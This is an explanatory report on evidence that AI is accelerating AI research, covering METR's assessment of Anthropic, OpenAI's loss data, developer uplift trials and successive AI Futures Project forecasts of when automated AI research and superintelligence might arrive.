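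How well a company adapts also depends on its people. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, find in their model that the same improvement in AI raises output more when more of the scientists are expert at using it. They therefore emphasise training and organisational design, but still consider human judgement indispensable for tasks such as weighing trade-offs or finding the best explanation for a surprising result, particularly where data are scarce. A company that reorganises well would therefore reduce the bottleneck but might not remove it.

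Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI has to contribute to AI research for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stops growing. They calculate the strength of the feedback loop between AI and AI research by multiplying the strengths of its links, so a bottleneck that halves AI's effect on research also halves the strength of the loop. In their rough calibration, each extra point on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and think it has been rising.

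So bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding improvements are probably still strong enough to prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, though that may change. In a note published by METR (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also uncertain, because it comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, who have misjudged this before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

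## Whether partial automation has already sped up AI progress

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how much AI had already sped up its own development, apart from surveys and counts of code. Then Anthropic gave METR access to its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far, although Anthropic removed much of the supporting data from the published version.

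### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR researchers were at Anthropic from mid-August to late October and together worked the hours of about 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

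METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace wouldn't have been surprising. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let it include models that were never released. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

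That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how the index converts test results into points. If a model goes from solving 80% of the tasks to 90%, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the extra tasks are, which nobody can observe directly. With other assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

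When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 exaggerates the change. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

Even a correct index measures only tasks with clear answers. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* found that the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Faster progress on tests may therefore exaggerate progress on real work, including research.

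### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

The estimate depends partly on ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident compute growth was not the explanation. But METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

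The interviews also suggested how AI could be responsible. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Faster coding should produce this kind of gain when there is enough compute for the extra experiments. The researcher's account doesn't show how many of those experiments led to better models.

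If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would still have been 1.2 times the old one. The progress multiplier would be 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, the multiplier would be about 1.2 if the pace rose only to 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 if it tripled. Even a multiplier of 1.2 would mean AI had sped up progress while people still ran the research. METR said that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently.

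Anthropic had reached a similar estimate with less confidence. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2, thought it more likely too high than too low, and still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. (It also thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, as it wrote in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).)

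Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the redactions as a sign that the full case is stronger than the public one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The inference is reasonable, since METR based its judgement on more than the index. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it probably doesn't settle the question either.

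### A jump, a late start or a lasting change

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored unusually well. Someone looking only at public models could therefore argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace.

Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on an index, and one unusually good model adds an extra 10 points halfway through the year. The year's total gain is 25 points, about 1.7 times the usual amount, although the pace was the same before and after the jump. It takes several later models to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster pace.

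Anthropic's unreleased models provide some of these. Mowshowitz writes that adding the newest models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and that a jump alone no longer fits. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast also matches the points quite well. That acceleration would still be substantial, but smaller than METR's main estimate.

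The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepting that the pace changed but disputing the cause. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models began to improve faster, by a similar factor, only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale RL a year later.

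Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough yet. If large-scale RL could double one company's pace without much help from AI, it could presumably do the same for another. A late start on large-scale RL might also help explain the lower estimate of 1.4, which covers models from all developers, including those that sped up earlier.

METR's account is partly compatible with this one, because it allows for other causes in late 2025. The two accounts differ on what has kept the pace high since then. METR's is right only if AI's help grew as the earlier causes faded, keeping the overall pace roughly the same. That could happen, especially if the gains from RL flatten as its compute reaches the limit described earlier. But Epoch AI's index rose in a straight line for almost two years after the 2024 change, so a year of steady, fast progress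 at Anthropic isn't by itself good evidence that AI is helping.

METR did have data that could help decide between these explanations. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic showed it separate metrics for pretraining and RL, including the training compute used for each. These would show whether Anthropic had expanded RL late and whether the timing fitted nostalgebraist's explanation. Outsiders would need at least a summary of those figures to judge that explanation.

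Tasks that recent RL has neglected could also provide evidence. If AI were improving AI research in general, progress on these tasks should eventually speed up too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a machine learning test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused RL on this kind of setting.

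### What OpenAI's pretraining loss can show

RL comes after pretraining, so it can't directly explain an acceleration in pretraining. This is why the loss data OpenAI published in November 2026 attracted so much attention. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured each model on the same unseen text from its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

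A fall of about 0.12 takes nine months at the new rate and would have taken more than five years at the old one. If AI is already good at improving pretraining, its effect might look like this, but other causes could produce the same curve.

The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI, after struggling to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed its problems, applied the methods that had accumulated, and then used computing power that it had not been able to put to good use. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months after Spud, which left enough time for another very large training run.

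A backlog makes the change look larger because it slows the fall in loss before the problem is solved and speeds it up afterwards. Spread evenly over the four years to November 2026, the total fall on METR's two trend lines is a little under 0.05 a year, which is about twice the old rate instead of seven times. AI may have helped OpenAI solve its problems and use the backlog, but the loss curve can't show whether it did.

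The early part of the curve may also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is concerned that the data may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so if the newer tokens are longer and harder to predict, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, making the early decline look too slow and the later acceleration too large. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

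The acceleration also doesn't appear in every measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note from December 5 about why the loss broke its trend while two capability indexes did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as reasoning tokens, so a better base model might raise test scores less than expected. METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its usual research.

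This mismatch complicates the question of how much AI contributed. Both companies had coding agents available in 2026, so an acceleration caused mainly by agents should probably have appeared at both. The public evidence at Anthropic is a capability index that rose faster, while at OpenAI it is a loss that fell faster without a matching break in the indexes. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, but Kaplan presented it as a contribution to shared measures for pacing development. A falling loss curve doesn't show whether people, agents or extra chips produced the improvement.

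### Trials that developers no longer wanted to join

Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment that lets developers use AI on a random half of their tasks, which should even out differences in skill, computing power and team size. METR ran its first such trial with experienced open-source developers, using data from February to June 2025, and found that AI slowed them down. The tools they used are now almost two years old.

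METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Start of data | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
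| Ten of the original group | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later results point towards a speedup, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers the results unreliable mainly because of who took part and which tasks they offered. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

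Leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most can make a trial greatly understate the time saved. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 75% on the other four. The average saving is 36%, but if the developer submits only the first six tasks, the trial will measure 10%. One participant described avoiding tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

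Some developers also failed to finish tasks that METR had told them to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while waiting, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks developers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than a year before, and that the second trial probably underestimates AI's effect. But it calls the trial very weak evidence of how much faster they were.

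Neither trial contradicts Anthropic's assessment. Both involved volunteers working on open-source software, and both began before Anthropic's models started improving faster. They also measured time per task, which leaves out the value of experiments that people would never have tried without AI. Still, they show that popular tools may save less time than their users think.

METR has considered ways to fix the design, including shorter trials with higher pay and a fixed set of tasks for every participant. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the rules, but would make recruitment even harder.

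### Why METR distrusts self-reported uplift

Asking people how much AI helps them is much easier, and their estimates have become very large. METR (2026) cites an estimate of about 4 times from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. A METR survey gave about 2 times. Both estimates came with strong warnings to treat them cautiously. By October 2026, Anthropic employees who answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average.

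METR gave those polls little weight because the respondents had hardly thought about their answers. Developers in the 2025 trial had also been wrong about whether AI sped them up at all, even after finishing the tasks. Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Mythos made Anthropic's staff four times as productive in the sense defined earlier.

Survey results also depend on wording and sample size. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the staff survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Unlike the Slack polls, this survey asked whether the model could automate research, and Anthropic used the answers as evidence that the risk was low. METR also objected that the company had overlooked that AI could greatly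 accelerate research before fully automating it. METR therefore distrusts surveys whether the answers make AI look powerful or weak.

However, the assessment implies that labour uplift is large. Under Redwood's formula from earlier, with no extra compute, a progress multiplier of 1.7 requires research to go about twice as fast, which in turn requires a labour uplift of about 3.5. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a higher labour uplift by starting from a progress multiplier of 2. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

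Cotra calculates that to double overall progress, algorithmic progress has to go perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast, because training compute continues to grow at its old rate. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the uplift has to be the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes more and more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that the uplift now needed is 10 times, and notes that this is close to the 12 times that staff report.

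The agreement can't confirm that AI caused the acceleration, because the first figure was derived by assuming that it did. It does show that a 12-fold uplift is compatible with a twofold increase in progress. If the acceleration has another cause, the required uplift is lower and the staff are overestimating their gains, as developers have done before.

### Separating AI from more compute and staff

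The calculations above also assume that Anthropic didn't respond to AI's help by using more compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to use more, because extra chips become more valuable when researchers can test ten ideas in the time they used to spend on one.

Under Redwood's formula, if AI makes researchers twice as productive and the price of chips stays the same, the company gains most by also doubling its compute for experiments. Research then goes twice as fast, with labour contributing a factor of only 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup, which is its exponent in the formula. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. When compute grows too, the labour uplift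 needed to double research speed falls from 3.5 to 2, which is below Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for help with coding.

METR's statement about training compute doesn't answer this argument, because a company can train its final models with no more compute than its old trend would predict and still run far more experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher from METR's interviews who was limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code. That fits Tadepalli's account, although METR also saw no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next year.

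The weak point is the assumption that extra chips cost no more than the previous ones. A company has to buy them or take them from training and from serving customers, and the cost of either can rise quickly. Barlark reports that, by Tadepalli's own calculation, AI's share returns to 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

"Due to AI" can also mean two different things. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the whole increase, in the sense that the company wouldn't have bought the chips without it. But if the company couldn't have obtained the chips, AI alone would have produced a smaller increase. The first sense helps explain what has happened so far, and the second matters more for predicting what happens when chips run short or a government limits compute for research.

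The most useful missing data are a company's monthly figures for experiment compute and research staff, starting before the acceleration. Suppose a company's research was going twice as fast as before, and it had 1.5 times as much compute and 1.2 times as many researchers as the old trends predicted. Compute and hiring would account for a factor of about 1.3. AI would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.5, which would require a labour uplift of about 2.1. With the other exponents that Greenblatt finds plausible, the uplift would be between 1.9 and 3.3. This estimate would also include the effect of anything missing from the records, such as a late expansion of RL or an unusually good idea.

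A company could get better evidence by running an experiment on its own research teams. When a new internal model is ready, the company could give it to a randomly chosen half of the teams at once and to the other half a month later, while keeping every team's staff and compute fixed. Judges who didn't know which teams had the model could then compare the results, including whether the improvements worked in larger models. Repeating the experiment while letting compute vary would show how much of the benefit depends on extra chips. The delay would slow half of the teams for a month, which is a drawback for the companies best placed to run the experiment because they are competing with each other.

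## How far apart the milestones are expected to fall

If METR's evidence implies a progress multiplier of 1.7, later milestones should also arrive sooner, because AI that speeds up research speeds up the development of the next AI. A single date for automated AI research describes the remaining milestones well enough if they fall within a few months of each other, but if they are years apart, it leaves out a long period in which AI is already changing the pace of progress while people still run the research.

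The most detailed estimates of these gaps come from the forecasters behind AI 2027, who revised them repeatedly between April 2025 and November 2026.

### From years of human work to months

AI 2027 estimated each gap in two steps. The forecasters first guessed how long a company that had reached one milestone would need to reach the next if its human researchers had the same chips but couldn't use the new AI for research. They then divided this human-only time by the progress multiplier they expected during the gap. Because the AI keeps improving during the gap, their simulation raised the multiplier gradually from its value at one milestone to its value at the next.

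The forecasters' estimate of the human-only time between the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depended on which skills the SC still lacked. They guessed two years if new training tasks could supply those skills without more compute, and about five years if the training would be much more expensive or would need new methods. They combined these cases into a median of four years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. They also gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR.

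They expected an SC to multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 5 and a SAR by 25. Four years of human work would take almost ten months if the multiplier stayed at 5, and about two months if it stayed at 25. The table shows what happens if the multiplier instead rises from 5 to 25, by the same percentage with each year of human work.

| Human work | Progress multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
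| First year | 5 to 7.5 | 2.0 months |
| Second year | 7.5 to 11 | 1.3 months |
| Third year | 11 to 17 | 0.9 months |
| Fourth year | 17 to 25 | 0.6 months |
| Total | | 4.8 months |

Including the 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to about four months, close to the 0.3 years from the published simulation.

The later gaps needed far more human work, 19 years from SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 95 years from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI). But the multiplier was expected to rise to 250 and then 2,000, so these gaps were also expected to take months. Assuming an SC in March 2027, the median dates were July 2027 for SAR, November 2027 for SIAR and April 2028 for ASI, close enough together that one date could reasonably summarize the whole sequence.

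These estimates were very uncertain, though. The 80% interval for the last human-only estimate ran from 2.4 years to a million years. Even with multipliers of 250 to 2,000, a million years of human work would take about 1,700 years, which helps explain why the interval for ASI ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Forecasts differed even for the first gap, where four people at the forecasting company FutureSearch had a combined median of 0.55 years, almost twice as long.

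The result also depends on how much AI helps at the start. In the table, the first year of human work takes up more than 40% of the calendar time because the multiplier is still low. If an SC multiplied progress by 2 instead of 5, the gap would be almost nine months.

### The December 2025 revision

The same kind of calculation applies before the first milestone, when AI is only partly automating research. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that, with Lifland's median settings, predicted a superhuman coder (SC) in December 2031. The AI 2027 version had predicted one in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on whether time horizons grew faster than exponentially. The forecast therefore moved about three to five years later. The forecasters gave a rough breakdown of the five-year difference.

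| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before SC | 2 years |
| Limits on compute for experiments, which the old model left out | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Updated estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |

Two mistakes made the old model's early speedup too large. One was assuming that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the help lasted. But faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the extra growth shrinks.

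The old model also overestimated the speedup from AI that was only partway to SC. It measured the distance in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and gave an AI halfway to SC half of the SC's speedup on a logarithmic scale. If AI starts with no effect and an SC multiplies the pace of progress by 5, the halfway AI multiplies it by √5, or about 2.2. A bug caused part of the overestimate, but the forecasters thought the method itself was also too optimistic.

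The AI Futures Project forecasters wrote that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had. Their own forecasts moved less than the model's because they had never fully trusted it. Lifland's median for SC was already 2030 when AI 2027 was published, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one. Replying to a reader of the December update, one of the forecasters, evidently Kokotajlo, said his own forecast had moved only two years, from 2027 to 2029. He also looked forward to real data on how much AI speeds up research before full automation, which would allow a check on the model.

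The new model also put the later milestones further apart. After adjusting its results by judgement, Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coder (AC) to ASI would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years.

In the model, the gaps tend to be shorter if the first milestone comes early. The feedback loop from research taste was at least as strong as in AI 2027 in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reached SC in 2027. This is partly because settings that make AI more useful before SC also make it more useful afterwards. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the pattern was right, since companies that reach the first milestone late may have so many chips by then that the later milestones follow very quickly. If the pattern holds, a single date is a better summary for someone who expects AC in 2027 than for someone who expects it in 2035.

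### Faster coding in 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, mainly because RL was flattening. But over the next few months, time horizons kept growing at the fast pace they had held since 2024.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and Lifland had moved to 4.5 months. If ten doublings remained, Kokotajlo's change alone would bring AC forward by 15 months.

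Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon an AC would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new pace. He made this change because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. No measurement could have settled it, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC.

That problem led to the August revision in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which is based mainly on coding uplift. Under Kokotajlo's median estimates, uplift minus 1 had to double a little over four times to reach AC. At five months per doubling, that would take 21 months and put AC in May 2028.

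The five-month doubling time was a compromise. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The last survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the simple method would put AC in November 2027. With five months, but an August uplift of 1.5 instead of 2, AC would need one more doubling and would come in October 2028.

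The full model allows the doublings to speed up as AI takes over more of the work. After further adjustments based on judgement, the median dates for AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The range of plausible dates was still very wide, with Lifland giving a 10% chance that AC would come after October 2070.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on coding uplift, time horizons and company revenue, gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person guessed the main inputs for all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously biased those inputs towards their existing views.

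The August version also made very short gaps less likely by including a delay that earlier versions had left out. When AI finds a better training method, the company still has to train a new model before it can benefit from the method. Halstead worried that there might be other overlooked delays, and gave a 25% chance that they would make the gap between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) at least six months.

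### A multiplier that the model had almost ruled out

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic provided the kind of data the forecasters had wanted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three.

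The formulas used earlier give a rough estimate of how far off the forecast was. On Kokotajlo's August trend, coding uplift would have reached about 2.5 in November. If coding is half of a researcher's work and AI helps with nothing else, that gives a labour uplift of about 1.6 and a progress multiplier of about 1.2. A multiplier of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of about 3.5, and so a coding uplift of about 12, which the trend would not reach until January 2028.

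Lifland and colleagues came to no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. One of their top candidates concerns how much AI speeds up coding when it is close to the AC threshold. Small errors can matter a great deal there because, under Amdahl's law, automating the last few tasks brings most of the speedup. If a model dates AI's rise from handling 90% of coding to 95% slightly too late, it could miss a doubling of coding uplift.

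AI may also have better research taste than the forecasters assumed. In the few simulations that produced a multiplier of 1.7 by November, AI typically had the research taste of a median researcher by September. Davidson also leaves open whether the cause is stronger coding uplift, better performance at AI research or something else.

Alternatively, the August forecast may have been about right and the 1.7 too high. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace were only 1.3 times the old one, which would imply a multiplier of about 1.2, as in the rough calculation.

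The forecasters mostly took the 1.7 at face value. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. In November all of them thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
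| Extend AI's recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first method gives the earliest date but depends most on the 1.7 figure. Fewer than 400 of the 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's August settings would remain after filtering, all with unusual combinations of assumptions. When the forecasters also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the SAR came later, because the filter excluded simulations in which the multiplier had grown too quickly. The other methods use different calculations, but most still rely on data from one company.

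The forecasters changed their minds quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's year-long period from full coding automation to superintelligence would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, the forecasters thought AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had projected for five months later.

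Assumptions about partial automation moved the dates by years in both directions. In December 2025, assuming a smaller speedup before SC pushed the model's date back by about two years. In November 2026, assuming a larger speedup brought Lifland's SAR date forward. That shift was at least two years, because a SAR must also be an AC and Lifland's median for AC had been January 2030. Leaving partial automation out of a forecast doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to assuming a multiplier of 1 until research is fully automated.

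### Doubts about the new dates

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not its full size. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He also noted that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can lead to very different dates.

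In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions the labour uplift behind the forecast. If AI makes researchers work seven times as fast, Redwood's formula implies that Anthropic should be more willing to lose 91% of its experiment compute than to lose its AI. Tadepalli doubts that the company's researchers would agree.

OpenAI had asked its own researchers about a similar trade. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. With 70% of the compute, research goes about 0.85 times as fast (0.7⁰·⁴⁵), so a labour uplift of about 1.3 would offset the loss. The progress multiplier would then be only about 1.1.

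The comparison is imperfect because the answers leave out the help GPT-5.2 already gave with coding, and because the researchers work at a different company. But the gap between 1.3 and 7 is so large that self-reported uplift seems a poor basis for exact dates.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a related objection to benchmark-based forecasts. At 80% success, the time horizons these forecasts imply were 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, a delay of 20 months if horizons double every four months. The delay could be longer, because OpenAI's horizon on real work also grew more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

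These differences don't translate directly into a delay for SAR. A forecaster who sets the required horizon from benchmarks can require a longer one, as Lifland did with an estimate of 125 years. But anyone who treats a one-year benchmark horizon as proof that AI can do a year of ordinary research probably expects that ability too early.

### From AI research to all office work

Even if a SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI could be years away. Tadepalli points out that METR's report contains evidence only about AI research, while many people with later forecasts expect the delay to come after a SAR arrives. AI may need data from other fields to become as good as their top experts, and better AI researchers can't always help a company collect that data faster. For example, a SAR might design an excellent way to train AI to manage construction projects, but someone would still have to find out which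 decisions had kept past projects on time.

Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI because it could be used to build better AI. A SAR might, for instance, find ways to learn from much less data. That would shorten the wait in fields where useful records already exist, but help less in fields where the results of a decision take years to appear.

Davidson thinks METR's report strongly supports an earlier date for full R&D automation, but only moderately supports a second conclusion often drawn with it, that progress would then keep accelerating until AI reached superintelligence. Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

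The AI Futures Project forecasts that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and gives roughly even odds that TED-AI will arrive by the end of that year. In many of the futures it considers likely, the two milestones are therefore less than a year apart. This gap has the least evidence behind it, because no one has yet seen AI research done entirely by AI, let alone how that would affect other professions.

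### Forecasts measured in decades

Many researchers have expected such broad abilities much later. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every possible task was 2047.

This milestone is much broader than a SAR, so someone could expect a SAR in 2028 and still agree with the median answer, about two decades later. It is also somewhat broader than TED-AI, which only has to match top experts at mental tasks. But definitions alone probably don't explain the difference of about twenty years from the AI Futures Project's latest dates. The academics also answered long before METR's report, so they didn't have the evidence that changed the AI Futures forecasts most.

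The wording of a milestone can change the forecasts. The same survey's median for machines that could fully automate every occupation was 2116, almost 70 years later than its median for a similar-sounding milestone. The results also depended heavily on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year, or in which year it would reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project takes this as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about such forecasts.

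There is some reason to doubt dates as late as these. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Eighteen months of underestimates are a good reason to move long forecasts earlier, but they don't show by how much. Forecasting the next benchmark score is also a different skill from forecasting when AI can do every office job.

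### Why one research speed may not be enough

Different kinds of AI research may speed up at different rates, but short and long forecasts often assume that research has a single speed that forecasters can measure and extend into the future. OpenAI's agents already pass most checks on training runs but fail at most of the complex inference coding. Similarly, research on small models can speed up while full-size training runs take as long as before.

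Suppose research consists of two kinds of work that each used to take half of the time, and AI doubles the speed of one kind every year but doesn't help with the other. If progress in either kind is useful by itself, the overall pace is the average of their speeds. If every improvement needs both, Amdahl's law limits the overall pace to less than twice the original, because the work AI doesn't help with still takes as long as before.

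| Year | Speed of the accelerating kind | Overall pace if either kind is useful alone | Overall pace if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.5 | 1.9 |

After one year, the two cases would be hard to tell apart with measurements as uncertain as METR's. By the fourth year, one pace is more than four times the other. A forecast that extends the first year's overall pace would miss this difference, because the difference depends on whether the slower kind of work holds back the faster kind.

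The distance between milestones also depends on which kinds of work are speeding up. If coding is accelerating but choosing experiments is not, AC could arrive soon and SAR much later. If both start to speed up together, the two milestones could be months apart, as AI 2027 forecast.

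## Whether anyone can tell when a threshold has been crossed

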